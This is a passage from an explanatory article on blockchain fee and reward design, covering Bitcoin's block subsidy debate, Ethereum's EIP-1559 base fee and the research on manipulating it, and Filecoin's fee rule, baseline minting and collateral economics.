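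A participant in *Addressing the Diminishing Block Subsidy* estimated how users might react to a price of 40 satoshis (hundred-millionths of a bitcoin) per unit of transaction size. Based on guesses about which transactions users would still make, the number of transactions per block would fall from 4,334 to 1,108. Fees would reach 0.167 bitcoins per block, about eight times the 2026 average but only 5% of the present subsidy.

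Jameson Lopp suggested shrinking the maximum block size when demand is low, so that users have to compete for space. He also pointed out that Bitcoin's software has no access to the dollar price of a bitcoin, so no such rule can target a given level of security in dollars.

Kılıç and Akar also describe a 2023 proposal by Budinský, Stančíková and Homoliak to pass part of each block's fees to the miners of later blocks. Miners would then gain less from replacing a high-fee block and would have some income from the start of the next one.

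### Permanent issuance and the 21 million limit

The proposal that opened the 2026 discussion would pay miners 0.25 new bitcoins a block forever, starting in 2040, when the subsidy would otherwise fall to about 0.195. The software would also burn a base fee. If it burned 0.25 bitcoins a block, the supply would stop growing, but that would require about 12 times the average fees of 2026. With no burning, the network would issue 13,140 bitcoins a year. The supply would then pass the 21 million limit after a little more than six years, since only about 82,000 bitcoins will remain to be issued in 2040.

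Supporters of a permanent subsidy argue that people who hold bitcoins without spending them benefit from mining and should help pay for it. Monero and Dogecoin already issue coins permanently. In Kılıç and Akar's model, a larger subsidy is the only change that shortens the mining gap while increasing both the number of machines and the work behind each block.

The developer Pieter Wuille called the proposal a non-starter but said permanent issuance might be a good idea for another currency. In Wuille's view, Bitcoin's value depends on confidence that nobody can change its rules, and users have known since 2009 that the supply is finite. If some users refused the change, the network would split, and its supporters would be running a new currency anyway.

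Greg Maxwell, another developer, questioned whether Bitcoin needs the money. Bitcoin Cash pays its miners only about $745 a block and still works, while Bitcoin's fees alone bring in twice that. The comparison is limited because Bitcoin carries far more value, which gives an attacker more to steal. Maxwell replied that users can protect large payments by waiting for more blocks.

Another participant disputed that Bitcoin's economic rules have always been fixed. Developers lowered the effective block size limit from 32 megabytes to one, and many people later defended the small limit as a way to make users pay for security. On this view, a large majority could legitimately change the issuance rule too if the network's survival depended on it.

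## Ethereum: a transaction price set by formula

Bitcoin's users bid for space in each block, and Ethereum's users did too until August 2021. Ethereum's users pay in ether (ETH) and usually quote prices in gwei, or billionths of an ether. An Ethereum transaction can run a program, so its price depends on how much computing it needs, which the network measures in units of gas. A simple transfer uses 21,000 gas. At 100 gwei per unit, it costs 0.0021 ETH, or $1.26 when an ether is worth $600.

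In the old auction, each user offered a price per unit of gas, miners filled their blocks with the highest offers, and the winners paid what they had bid. Suppose a user would pay up to 150 gwei and bids 100. If the lowest winning bid is 60, the user has overpaid by about 40. If it is 110, the user misses the block despite being willing to pay enough to get in. The best bid is just above the lowest winning bid, which nobody knows until the block appears.

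### The base fee

Ethereum's founder, Vitalik Buterin, proposed replacing most of this guesswork with a price that the software calculates. The change, EIP-1559 (Ethereum Improvement Proposal 1559), took effect on 5 August 2021. Users now pay at least a base fee per unit of gas for every transaction. The software sets this base fee before each block and burns it once it is paid.

To set the fee, the software needs some measure of demand. The ledger doesn't record transactions that missed out, so a run of full blocks could mean that the price is exactly right or far too low. EIP-1559 therefore lets blocks grow to twice a target size. The base fee changes by one eighth of the proportional gap between a block's gas use and the target:

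next base fee = base fee × (1 + (1/8) × (gas used − target) / target).

A full block uses twice the target and raises the fee by 12.5%, while an empty block lowers it by the same percentage. Ten full blocks in a row multiply the fee by 1.125¹⁰, or about 3.25.

*Transaction Fee Mechanism Design for the Ethereum Blockchain* (Roughgarden, 2020) gives a demand curve in which users want 30 million gas per block at a price of zero and 150,000 less for each extra gwei. With a target of 12.5 million, the fee settles at about 117 gwei. If it starts at 80, users want 18 million gas, 44% above the target, so the fee rises by 5.5% to 84.4. The next block raises it to 88.5, and after ten blocks it is about 109. The fee would overshoot if users were much more sensitive to price. If a 1% rise in the fee cut demand by more than 16%, each correction would be more than twice as large as it should be, and the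 swings would grow.

Adjusting the fee by percentages also biases it slightly downward. One full and one empty block together multiply the fee by 9/8 × 7/8 = 63/64, lowering it by 1.6% even though the two blocks average exactly the target. If every block were either full or empty, about 53% would have to be full to hold the fee steady, and average use would be 6% above the target.

Users add a tip for the miner and set a fee cap, the most they will pay for the base fee and tip combined. With a base fee of 100 gwei, a user with a tip of 4 and a cap of 200 pays 104, of which the miner receives 4. A user with a tip of 10 and a cap of 105 pays 105, so the miner receives only 5.

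The target was 15 million gas in August 2021. Block producers have raised it since, and *EIP-7918* (Elowsson, Adams and D'Amato, 2025) uses 30 million in an example. The maximum is still twice the target, and the adjustment factor is still one eighth.

### Three tests for a fee rule

Roughgarden judges fee rules by three tests. Miners should gain nothing by adding fake transactions or by choosing transactions differently from the way the designer intended. Users should have an obvious best bid that doesn't depend on what others bid. And miners and users together should gain nothing by settling privately instead of through the protocol. All three tests apply to a single block and assume the miner cares only about income from that block.

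| Rule | Miners follow it | Obvious best bid | No gain from private deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay-as-bid auction | yes | no | yes |
| All winners pay the lowest winning bid | no | almost | almost |
| Pay-as-bid auction, part of each bid burned | yes | no | no |
| EIP-1559 | yes | except in demand spikes | yes |
| EIP-1559, miner keeps some or all of the base fee | yes | except in demand spikes | no |
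| EIP-1559 with a fixed tip | yes | yes | except in demand spikes |

Under EIP-1559, miners don't profit from adding fake transactions, because no transaction in a block affects what the others pay. At a base fee of 100 gwei, a fake transfer costs the miner 0.0021 ETH in burned fees and earns them nothing.

In ordinary conditions, a user's best bid is a cap equal to what the transaction is worth to them and a tip that covers the miner's cost of including it, regardless of what others bid. That cost is small but not zero, because larger blocks spread through the network more slowly and are more likely to lose to a competing block. If the cost is 2 gwei and the base fee is 100, a user who values inclusion at 150 pays 102. If the base fee rises to 160, the transaction waits.

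### Why the software burns the fee

If miners kept the base fee, they could privately refund part of it to users. Suppose the fee is 100 gwei and a user values inclusion at only 40. The user pays 100 on the ledger, and the miner refunds 70. The user pays a net 30 for something worth 40, and the miner earns 30 for something that costs it 2. The base fee would no longer exclude users who value inclusion at less than the fee, and users would go back to bidding against one another, but privately. Because the software burns the base fee, the miner would have to pay any refund with its own money.

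Burning part of the payment without a base fee also fails. If a user bids 60 in a pay-as-bid auction that burns half, the miner gets 30. The user could bid nothing on the ledger and pay the miner 45 privately, which leaves each of them 15 better off. Roughgarden concludes that Ethereum could not sensibly have adopted either the base fee or the burning without the other.

The fee doesn't have to be burned, as long as the block's own miner doesn't get it. The software could pay it to a foundation or to the miners of later blocks. But paying later miners protects less well against a large miner, because one that produces 30% of blocks would expect to get back about 30% of the fee. Burning the fee benefits everyone who holds ether, much as a company's share buyback benefits the remaining shareholders.

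### Demand spikes

The users' test fails when the base fee is so low that more users are willing to pay it than the block can fit. Suppose the base fee is 50 gwei, the block has room for two more transactions, and three users value inclusion at 150, 120 and 90 gwei. All three are willing to pay the base fee, so the miner takes the two highest tips. The user with the lowest value can afford to tip almost 40 gwei, and the other two have to guess how much of that this user will offer, so they are in a pay-as-bid auction again, with 50 gwei added to every bid.

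The problem lasts until the base fee reaches the market-clearing price. If that price suddenly quadruples, the fee takes 12 full blocks to reach it, or just over two and a half minutes at the 2021 rate of one block every 13 seconds.

Fixing the tip in the software would restore the obvious bid, because users couldn't outbid one another. But the miner would then have no reason to prefer a user who values inclusion at 150 over one who values it at 90. If the first user were left out, they could pay the miner privately for inclusion, so the rule would fail the private-deal test instead.

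### What no fee rule can do

*Foundations of Transaction Fee Mechanism Design* proves that this trade-off is unavoidable. If blocks have a limited size and each user's preferences come down to a single number (what inclusion is worth), no rule that confirms at least some transactions can both make truthful bidding every user's best choice and leave a miner and one user with nothing to gain from a private deal. This holds even for rules that use lotteries. The test for private deals differs from Roughgarden's, under which a rule fails if the miner and the users could all gain at once. Here, a miner and one user may profit at the expense of everyone else.

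The first step of the proof, which Tang and Zhang also give, shows that the miner can't earn anything from fees. If truthful bidding is a user's best choice, a very small exaggeration costs the user almost nothing. If higher bids earned the miner more, the user and miner could agree to exaggerate the bid and share the gain. So the miner's fee income can't depend on anyone's bid, and since it is zero when everyone bids zero, it is always zero.

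This leads to a contradiction when many users compete for a block. Suppose that a user who values inclusion at $100 expects to gain $10 when few others are bidding. Now 1,000 such users compete for a block with 50 places. A miner that earns nothing from fees loses nothing by agreeing with one of them to ignore the others, and that user would then expect to gain $10. The rule removes the incentive for this deal only if it already gives each of the 1,000 users an expected gain of at least $10. Nobody can gain more than $100 from a place, so each user needs at least a 10% chance of getting one, which would require at least 100 places in a block that has only 50.

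The theorem does not apply to EIP-1559 when the base fee is high enough for everyone willing to pay it to fit in the block, because the size limit then has no effect. *Foundations of Transaction Fee Mechanism Design* avoids the theorem in another way, by counting the cost of cheating. A fake or inflated bid that fails in one block may stay in the queue, and its sender may have to pay for it later. If cheats expect to bear even a small part of this cost, a rule that confirms a random selection of the eligible bids can pass all three tests. The smaller the expected cost, the fewer transactions the rule can confirm. This approach suits Bitcoin better than Ethereum, because an Ethereum user may be able to write a transaction that expires after a given block.

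### Miners who plan ahead

A miner who expects to produce more than one block has a reason to push the base fee down, because users can then pay in tips what they would otherwise burn. Roughgarden (2020) judged that manipulating the fee over many blocks appeared as hard as colluding in the old auction. Azouvi, Goren and colleagues (2023), in *Base Fee Manipulation In Ethereum's EIP-1559 Transaction Fee Mechanism*, found that a miner could profit from such manipulation while producing well under half of the network's blocks.

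In their model, demand is the same at every block. When the attacker's turn comes after another miner's block, it produces an empty one. It loses the tips, and the base fee falls by an eighth. If it also wins the next block, it fills that block only to the target, so that the fee stays low, and collects most of the difference from users in higher tips. The attack pays if

*p* > *ε* / (*φb* + (1 − *α*)*ε*),

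where *p* is the attacker's share of blocks, *ε* is the usual tip, *b* is the usual base fee, *φ* is the adjustment factor of one eighth, and *α* is the fraction of the tip that users get to keep for cooperating.

With a base fee of 100 gwei, a tip of 4 and an *α* of one half, users normally pay 104. After the empty block, the base fee is 87.5 and users pay 102, so the miner receives 14.5. Over a run of consecutive blocks, an honest miner earns an average of 4/(1 − *p*) per unit of gas in a target-size block, while the attacker earns 14.5*p*/(1 − *p*). The attack is therefore profitable when the miner's share *p* exceeds 4/14.5, or about 28%. With a usual tip of 2 gwei, the threshold falls to 15%. Azouvi and colleagues note that one entity already controlled more than 30% of the tokens staked on Ethereum, and they show that smaller miners may find it worthwhile to join an attack in progress.

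These thresholds are probably too low for an attacker that can't be sure of winning the next block. The formula includes only tips, but a miner who leaves a block empty also gives up other income. Miners can profit from the order in which they place transactions, for example by buying a token just before a large purchase raises its price. If this extractable value equals three sevenths of a miner's tips, roughly the proportion on Ethereum in late 2021, the threshold rises from 28% to 35%. The attack also depends on users being willing to tip 14.5 gwei. If their wallets keep setting the tip at 4 gwei, the miner loses one block's tips and gains little.

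However, Ethereum's current way of choosing miners helps the attacker. Since September 2022 it has chosen them by lottery from people who lock up ether, and it publishes the schedule several minutes ahead. A miner assigned two consecutive blocks therefore knows before the first that it will also get the second. In the example, it gives up 4 gwei on the first block and gains 10.5 gwei on the second, however small its share of the network.

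### Charging for entry

A miner has a monopoly over which transactions are included for the length of one block. *Revisiting the Primitives of Transaction Fee Mechanism Design* (Ganesh, Thomas and Weinberg, 2024) shows how the miner could use that power without breaking the protocol's rules, by announcing that it will leave out anyone who doesn't pay it a private entry fee.

Suppose ten users value inclusion at 1, 2, 3, ..., 10 gwei more than the base fee, and the block has room for all of them. If the miner includes everyone, it earns nothing beyond its costs. If it charges 5 gwei, the six users at 5 or above can pay, and the miner earns 30 gwei. The other four miss the block although they were willing to pay the base fee. Roughgarden's tests don't rule this out, because the miner hasn't added fake transactions and the fee only moves money from the users to the miner, which doesn't make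 them jointly better off.

How much a miner could charge depends on what happens in the next block, which the model leaves out. If the next miner charges no entry fee, a user who refuses to pay waits a few seconds longer. Someone sending money to a relative would hardly notice, but a trader trying to profit from a price difference might pay a great deal to avoid the delay. The threat is more serious if one miner produces many of the blocks or most miners charge similar fees.

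Ganesh and colleagues suggest letting the miner use its monopoly openly. In their preferred auction, users submit encrypted bids, the miner sets a minimum price without seeing them, and users do best by bidding truthfully. The miner then has no reason to run a separate scheme in private, but it may profit by colluding with an individual user. They prove that no rule that confirms any transactions can be simple for users and miners, remove the gain from private entry fees, and prevent all profitable collusion, even if blocks have unlimited room.

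### What happened after August 2021

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Analysis of EIP-1559*, compared Ethereum in the 16 days before the change with a similar period in the second half of August. To measure how long users waited, they ran four computers in North America and Europe that recorded when each transaction first appeared.

| Median wait within a block | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
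| Fastest quarter of blocks, up to | 10.7 seconds | 5.5 seconds |
| Middle block | 16.9 seconds | 10.4 seconds |
| Slowest quarter of blocks, at least | 34.0 seconds | 18.6 seconds |

Waits fell for people who used the new type of bid and for those who kept the old one. With data up to 21 October, the median wait was still 41% shorter than before. Liu and colleagues suggest that easier bidding and flexible block sizes both helped, but they can't separate the two effects because both changes arrived on the same day. Blocks that can double in size would shorten queues even if users bid no better than before.

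Bids looked much as the theory predicts. Users set caps well above what they paid and kept tips low, with the median tip almost always under 10 gwei and later under 3. Full blocks can make users compete on tips, and about 20% of blocks were full. Most of these may have filled because they took longer than average to find, rather than because demand suddenly rose. Miners found blocks at random intervals in 2021, so even if transactions had arrived at a steady rate equal to the target, about 13.5% of blocks would have taken more than twice the average time and filled up.

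Liu and colleagues measured price volatility within a block by dividing the gap between the 75th and 25th percentiles of prices paid by the median. This measure rose from 0.26 to 0.34 just after the change, when blocks mixed old and new bids. Their regression predicts that it would fall to 0.10 if everyone used the new bids, but this is a linear extrapolation beyond the data, since perhaps half of transactions used them by November. Prices remained unstable over time. The base fee mostly moved between 30 and 200 gwei, and an earlier study by Reijsbergen and colleagues found that block sizes swung chaotically.

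The average fee changed little at first and rose two weeks later, for reasons the study couldn't identify. Roughgarden had predicted that no fee rule would make Ethereum much cheaper, because high fees came from a shortage of block space. Users of the new bids paid a median of 45 gwei, compared with 54 for the old type, but early adopters were probably more sophisticated bidders anyway.

The main change for miners was that they did not receive the base fee. Excluding the fixed block reward, extractable value rose from about 15% to 30% of their income, mainly because other fee income shrank. This gives miners more reason to invest in reordering transactions, which the base fee does not discourage.

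### A separate price for data

Many Ethereum users now transact on rollups, cheaper networks that process transactions themselves and post the data to Ethereum in large packets called blobs. Blobs have their own target and base fee. The fee rises when blocks carry more blobs than the target and falls when they carry fewer.

This feedback stopped working because rollups paid ordinary gas for the transaction carrying each blob, as well as the blob fee. When that gas made up nearly the whole cost, lowering the blob fee attracted no extra use, so the software kept cutting it until it reached the minimum of one wei, a billionth of a gwei. At that level, Elowsson and colleagues calculate, a 10% change in the blob fee could alter a rollup's total cost by 0.0000001%. When demand returned, blocks had to stay nearly full for more than an hour before the fee mattered again, and rollups competed on tips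 in the meantime.

Ethereum's Fusaka upgrade of December 2025 introduced a floor for the blob fee. If a blob costs less than 8,192 units of ordinary gas, the blob fee can rise but not fall. A blob contains 131,072 units of blob gas, so the floor per unit is 8,192/131,072, or one sixteenth, of the ordinary base fee. At a base fee of 16 gwei, the blob fee can't settle below 1 gwei. If a rollup also spends 10,500 units of ordinary gas per blob, the blob fee makes up at least 8,192/18,692, or 44%, of the total. A 10% increase in the blob fee then raises the total by at least 4.4%, which the rollup's operator is much more likely to notice.

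*EIP 7918 3 reasons 1 trick* explains that if ordinary gas became cheap enough, a floor fixed in gwei could make blobs cost more than posting the same data in an ordinary transaction. With the linked floor, the minimum price of a byte in a blob is always 1/256 of the price of posting it that way. However, if Ethereum expands its room for blobs much faster than its room for computation, ordinary gas could stay expensive and keep the linked floor too high.

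### Filecoin changes the signal

Filecoin adopted a version of EIP-1559 in 2020, before Ethereum did. Storage providers have to pay the base fee to submit their daily proofs, and Filecoin has described large swings in the fee that made some of these proofs too expensive to submit.

The rule suited Filecoin poorly because Ethereum has one block producer at a time, while Filecoin usually has several in each 30-second round. *FWSS network capacity & gas forecast* puts the average at 4.9 blocks a round, each with a target of 5 billion gas and a maximum of 10 billion. The producers choose from the same queue without coordinating, so they often pick the same transactions, and the software counts each repeated transaction only once.

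Suppose five producers all fill their blocks with the same 10 billion gas of high-paying transactions. Every block is full and other users are still waiting, but the software counts the duplicated transactions only once. It therefore measures 10 billion gas against a target of 25 billion for the round and lowers the fee. In *Add FIP*, the developer wjmelements argued that this made the base fee much harder to raise than to lower and left it stuck at its minimum of 100 attoFIL (an attoFIL is a billionth of a billionth of a FIL).

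The remedy, FIP-0115, went live in May 2026 as part of a larger upgrade. The base fee now rises when a chosen percentile of users' tips is more than one eighth of the base fee, and falls when that percentile is less than one eighth or when blocks are empty enough. At the old minimum base fee, a tip above 12.5 attoFIL at that percentile raises the fee. High tips are a direct sign that users are outbidding one another, which a base fee should prevent. This sign remains visible even when several blocks contain copies of the same transaction. Filecoin (2026) expected the change to make costs more predictable for providers, but made that prediction at launch, before there was any data to test it.

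Any user could also exploit the old count by sending each producer a different transaction with the same sequence number. Only one of these transactions could take effect and incur a fee, but the software counted them all as demand, so the user could drive up the base fee without paying for the rest. wjmelements proposed counting each set of conflicting transactions only once.

Tips are easier to hide than gas use. A transaction has to appear on the ledger to take effect, but its sender can pay the producer off the ledger. If enough producers took their tips privately, the ratio on the ledger would stay below one eighth and the base fee would fall. Users would then have more to spend on private tips.

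## Filecoin: rewards tied to a storage-capacity target

Filecoin uses feedback for its block reward as well as its transaction fee. Part of the reward depends on how the network's total storage compares with a target called the baseline, which doubles every year. Providers beat the target for almost two years and then fell far short of it.

### How a provider earns

A provider adds storage in units called sectors, each of 32 or 64 gibibytes (1 GiB is about 1.07 gigabytes), and commits each sector for a fixed period. It must first seal the sector, a heavy computation that makes later proofs of storage possible, and pledge FIL as collateral. Filecoin (2020) introduced empty "committed capacity" sectors so that providers could earn block rewards while waiting for clients and add client data later.

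A provider needs at least 10 tebibytes (TiB) of storage to enter the lottery for blocks, according to Filecoin. Above that minimum, a provider with 1% of the network's weighted capacity wins about 1% of the rewards. Certified client data currently has ten times the weight of other storage, but an accepted redesign will replace this rule in a coming upgrade, according to Filecoin TLDR. The weights affect only each provider's share of the rewards. The total depends on raw capacity, which counts every byte once.

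### Two schedules and a slow clock

Before launch, the designers simulated an ordinary declining reward and concluded that providers would rush in, collect the large early payments and leave, even if clients lost data. Filecoin's *Minting Model* explains that they therefore put only 30% of the reward allocation on such a schedule and made the other 70% depend on capacity. Filecoin's *Block Reward Minting* sets out the rules for both parts. With *t* in years since the chain started and tokens in millions,

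simple issuance = 330 × (1 − 2^(−*t*/6))

baseline issuance = 770 × (1 − 2^(−*θ*/6)).

Both parts have a six-year half-life, but the baseline part's half-life is in effective network time, *θ*, which passes more slowly when the network has too little storage.

To calculate *θ*, the software adds up capacity over time. The baseline starts at 2.5 exbibytes (EiB, about 1.15 million terabytes each), so a network exactly on the baseline accumulates 3.6 EiB-years in its first year. Effective time is how long such a network would have needed to accumulate what the real one has. Capacity above the baseline doesn't count. If the total so far is *A* EiB-years, then

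*θ* = log₂(1 + 0.277*A*).

Suppose a network's storage capacity is always half the baseline. In its first year it accumulates 1.8 EiB-years, which a network at the baseline would have reached in seven months, so *θ* is 0.58 years. The baseline part of the reward pays out 50 million tokens instead of 84 million, while the simple part still pays 36 million.

| | On the baseline | Half the baseline | Constant 2.5 EiB |
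|---|---|---|---|
| Effective time after 1 year | 1.00 years | 0.58 years | 0.76 years |
| Effective time after 6 years | 6.00 years | 5.02 years | 2.37 years |
| Baseline tokens issued after 6 years | 385 million | 339 million | 184 million |

The network at half the baseline never falls more than a year behind, because its capacity also doubles every year. By the sixth year, its clock runs at 98% of normal speed. But a network that stayed at 2.5 EiB would take 91 years to release half of the 770 million tokens. Filecoin describes unissued rewards as deferred, which is accurate under the formula, but a delay that long is hardly different from a cancellation for someone buying disks.

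The simple part also declines, so the statement in Filecoin's documentation that it will always pay 5.5 FIL per block is out of date. The lottery produces an average of five wins every 30 seconds, which works out at about 7.3 FIL per win at the start and 3.5 FIL in December 2026.

### How fast the baseline grows

Filecoin's specification sets the baseline's annual growth at 100%, so it doubles every year. Karra, Mellan and colleagues (2023), in *An Agent-Based Model Framework for Utility-Based Cryptoeconomies*, describe it as doubling every two years, although the growth rate in their formula, (ln 2)/365 per day, correctly gives yearly doubling. By late February 2026 the chain had run for 5,796,404 rounds of 30 seconds, or 5.51 years. Yearly doubling gives a baseline of about 114 EiB at that point, which matches the 114.5 EiB that Reiers reports in *Daybreak*, a proposal to change the reward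 rules. Doubling every two years would give only 17 EiB. The specification sets the starting value at 2.889 exabytes, or 2.5 EiB, but Karra and colleagues print it as 2.889 EiB, which is 15% too high.

Filecoin's designers chose a baseline that doubles every year, expecting the community to slow it once the network held between 1% and 10% of the world's storage. They estimated that the world's storage was growing 40% a year and that the baseline started at less than 0.01% of it. At those rates, a network that kept pace with the baseline would need about 13 years or more to reach 1%, so the target assumed that the doubling would continue for more than a decade.

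### Capacity since launch

The network had about 0.6 EiB of storage capacity in the week after its public launch in October 2020. Capacity first reached the baseline on 2 April 2021, according to BlockScience's *Filecoin Network Crosses Baseline Sustainability Target for First Time*. Reiers puts the peak at about 17 EiB in August 2022. ChainCatcher's *Messari releases Filecoin Q3 report* (2025) gives 3.0 EiB for the third quarter of 2025, and Reiers gives 2.17 EiB for late February 2026.

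| Date | Raw capacity (EiB) | Baseline (EiB) |
|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| April 2021 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| August 2022 | 17 | 10 |
| February 2023 | 14 | 14 |
| September 2025 | 3.0 | 86 |
| February 2026 | 2.2 | 114.5 |

On the day of the first crossing, the effective clock was 102 days behind, at 21 December 2020. *Minting Model* therefore wrongly describes total issuance as identical to ordinary decay once the network reaches the baseline, because the clock catches up only gradually. The formula implies that it ran 21% faster than the calendar at first and was still about 26 days behind in February 2023.

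The crossing was evidence that providers would respond to the reward, but it was little evidence of client demand because it measured only storage capacity. BlockScience nevertheless wrote that it put the chicken-and-egg problem of supply and demand "safely in the rearview mirror". Providers kept adding capacity long after the network had met its target. Above the baseline, more capacity doesn't increase total issuance, but each provider still wins a larger share by adding disks, just as a Bitcoin miner does by adding machines. By August 2022, capacity was about 70% above the baseline.

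In December 2022, *Baseline Crossing* (2022) predicted that capacity would fall below the baseline in mid-February 2023, and Filecoin's documentation confirms that full-speed rewards ended that month. The analysis attributed the decline to market conditions, including China's crackdown and the crash in cryptocurrency prices. The reward rule can't have started the decline, because capacity fell from 17 to 14 EiB while the baseline part of the reward was still being paid in full.

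The rule may have made the decline worse afterwards. *Baseline Crossing* predicted that providers' returns would stay stable after the crossing. Below Filecoin's baseline, the baseline payout shrinks along with capacity, so the payout per unit of capacity stays the same however many providers leave. On Bitcoin, by contrast, returns rise when miners leave, which helps stop the exodus.

Suppose a network has 100 units of storage, exactly its baseline, and pays 100 tokens a week, 30 from the simple part of the reward and 70 from the baseline part. A token is worth $1 and a unit costs $1 a week to run, so providers break even. If the token falls to 50 cents, a unit needs two tokens a week to cover its cost. With a fixed reward of 100 tokens, half the units would leave and the other 50 would break even. Under Filecoin's rule, the baseline part pays 0.7 tokens per unit, so the simple part has to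 supply the other 1.3. Its 30 tokens can do that for only 23 units, so capacity falls by 77% instead of 50%.

The designers intended the simple part to cushion shocks, and in this example nothing else does. Real providers would leave more slowly, because they have already paid for their disks and some of their costs are in FIL and fall with its price. The example shows the direction of the rule's effect, but not how much of the actual decline the rule caused.

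Chan (2026), in *Filecoin Network 2026 Overview & Update*, puts block rewards at about 21.7 million FIL a year in September 2026. By the formula, roughly 19 million of that comes from the simple part, leaving less than 3 million from the baseline part. If the network had met its baseline throughout, it would have been receiving about 44 million a year from the baseline part.

### Paying for capacity that nobody bought

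The issuance formula counts bytes but does not include what clients pay, so an empty sector counts as much towards the baseline as one holding client data. Filecoin (2020) warned that providers who cared more about block rewards than client fees might fill their disks with data they had generated themselves, and proposed giving verified data extra weight to address this. That weight changes who receives the reward, but providers can still meet the capacity target just as easily with empty disks.

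Clients' payments were negligible compared with block rewards, which made up more than 99.9% of providers' revenue in the first quarter of 2023, according to figures from the research firm Messari reprinted by ChainCatcher. Even in the third quarter of 2025, after most of the capacity had gone, only 36% of what remained was in use. Chan reports that payments through Filecoin's own payment system were running at $59,327 a year at the end of August 2026. Even at ten cents per FIL, the year's block rewards would be worth more than 36 times that amount. Clients can also pay providers outside that system, so total storage revenue is higher, but the block reward did not depend on any of these payments.

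### Collateral that rises and falls with the token

Most of a provider's collateral is what Filecoin calls the consensus pledge. In the version that Karra and colleagues model, a provider adding weighted capacity Δ*P* must lock

0.3 × *S* × Δ*P* / max(*P*, *b*),

where *S* is now the circulating supply of FIL, *P* is the network's weighted capacity and *b* is the baseline. With 600 million FIL in circulation, a network of 20 EiB and a baseline of 10, adding 0.2 EiB locks 1.8 million FIL. If the baseline is 40 EiB, the same addition locks only 0.9 million.

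Because the pledge is in FIL, a provider is betting on the token as well as running a storage business. Reiers estimates that in February 2026 an empty sector returned about 23% on its pledge, which the issuance formula suggests is a yearly figure. Suppose a provider pledges 100 FIL at $4 each, earns 23 FIL over a year, sells them at the end and pays $20 for electricity. It can buy the pledge with dollars or borrow it at 10% interest, payable in FIL:

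| FIL price after a year | Profit if no pledge were needed | Profit if it buys the pledge | Profit if it borrows the pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | $26 | −$174 | $6 |
| $4 | $72 | $72 | $32 |
| $8 | $164 | $564 | $84 |

The provider that buys its pledge loses $174 when the price of FIL halves, even though its disks ran without fault. It also can't sell the pledge as the price drops, because the tokens stay locked until the sector's term ends and leaving early incurs a penalty. Borrowing the pledge removes most of this risk, since the dollar value of the debt falls with that of the collateral, but the provider then depends on finding someone to lend it FIL.

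Providers reacted to this exposure in the first week. The Block's *Filecoin miners are holding back their growth plans because of the network's economic model* reported in October 2020 that a 32 GiB sector required a pledge of 0.19 FIL, while the network released each block reward over 180 days. YunOS, the largest provider with about 10% of capacity, had been adding more than 1,000 TiB a day before launch. Continuing at that pace would have required pledging about 6,000 FIL a day, while a 10-FIL block reward released less than 0.06 FIL a day. YunOS cut its additions to under 200 TiB the day after launch and then to almost nothing.

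Li Bai, a developer at 6Block, another provider with about a tenth of the network, told The Block that each provider was unwilling to lock up a FIL now in return for later ones that might be worth less, and that this was not a strike. Filecoin's designers had foreseen a shortage of tokens at launch, so they had kept the up-front pledge small and taken the rest of the collateral out of later rewards. But this withheld tokens that providers needed for new pledges. Protocol Labs, the company behind Filecoin, responded with a plan to release 25% of each reward immediately, which is why only three quarters of it now arrives in instalments. Price taking does not describe this episode well, because a few companies held much of the capacity and their decisions to wait flattened the growth of the whole network.

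The pledge formula was also supposed to help the network recover. Weighted capacity fell below the baseline on 17 December 2023, according to *Jan 2024 - Filecoin SitRep* (2024) by CryptoEconLab, a research group that studies Filecoin. From then on, the rising baseline reduced the pledge for each new sector, which increased the return per FIL locked. CryptoEconLab called this a resilient feature that would attract investment, but its forecasts showed the network shrinking. Weighted capacity stayed below the baseline even when the forecasts assumed 20% more new storage, renewals and verified data. Catching up within a year would take at least $800 million at $5 per FIL, nearly as much as the $880 million already locked in the network.

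The investment didn't come, and capacity kept falling. A high return in FIL has little appeal to someone who expects the dollar price to drop. Smaller pledges also make the ledger cheaper to attack, as CryptoEconLab warned. In November 2024 Filecoin began phasing in a new formula that bases 30% of the consensus pledge on the network's actual weighted capacity, with no baseline in the denominator. At the February 2026 figures of 18.5 EiB of weighted capacity and a baseline of 114.5 EiB, the new formula requires about 2.6 times as many tokens as the old one. The larger pledge protects the ledger better but lowers the return for anyone thinking of joining.

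### A simulation with different kinds of provider

Karra and colleagues, who worked at CryptoEconLab, built an agent-based simulation of Filecoin in which storage providers differ from one another, unlike the identical miners in Zhang's model. Each simulated day, every agent decides how much storage to add and renew. The program adds up these decisions and updates rewards, collateral and the circulating supply, which the agents then use to make the next day's decisions.

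The simplest type of agent adds the same amount of storage every day. A second type forecasts how much FIL it will earn per FIL pledged and adds storage only if that ratio exceeds a threshold. The third calculates the present value of future rewards minus costs for several commitment periods and chooses the most valuable, or does nothing if they all lose money. Agents can also differ in size, in how heavily they discount future income, and in whether they store verified data.

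The simulation drops the assumption of identical miners, but its agents still act largely as price takers. A large agent's storage lowers everyone's reward per sector, but the agent bases its decisions on forecasts from past trends and yesterday's pledge, without considering how its own purchase will change them. Unlike Zhang's miners, the agents also look ahead, which partly answers the Lucas critique, although their rules and thresholds stay fixed when the protocol changes.

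Karra and colleagues tested the model by feeding in the storage that real providers had added and renewed each day. The simulated totals for minted and circulating FIL closely followed the historical ones, which is good evidence that they had the protocol's accounting right. The test did not evaluate the agents, because it replaced their decisions with historical records.

The lending experiment used two groups of present-value agents, one storing only verified data and the other only empty sectors. The verified group earned more at every borrowing rate, which Karra and colleagues attribute to verified data's tenfold weight. Both groups earned more when borrowing rates were low. As rates rose, rewards began to oscillate. The paper doesn't explain why, but agents with the same cutoff would all stop adding storage at once and then all start again, much like miners around Bitcoin's mining gap.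 When the empty-sector group discounted the future twice as heavily, it did better than before at a borrowing rate of 30%, but not at lower rates.

Karra and colleagues conclude that competitive lending markets could help the network grow and raise providers' returns. The growth is plausible, but the higher returns might not last, because under free entry cheap loans would also attract new providers. The published equations also leave out clients and FIL's dollar price, so the simulation can't show whether anyone would use the added storage or what would happen to a leveraged provider if the price crashed.

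For the wealth experiment, Karra and colleagues divided the starting capital among five fixed-amount agents in different ways, keeping the total storage added the same. In one version, each agent had 20%. In another, one agent had 50% and the others 12.5% each, and in the last the shares ranged from 33% down to 7%. The smaller agents' rewards declined relative to those of the largest. This result follows from the model's assumptions that an agent's capital determines how much storage it can add and renew each day, and that rewards depend on storage. The agents don't reinvest their earnings or react to their returns. A test of whether Filecoin concentrates wealth would have to let them do both, and would need records of how much storage small and large providers actually add for each FIL they own.

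## Filecoin: from rewarding verified data to rewarding paid usage

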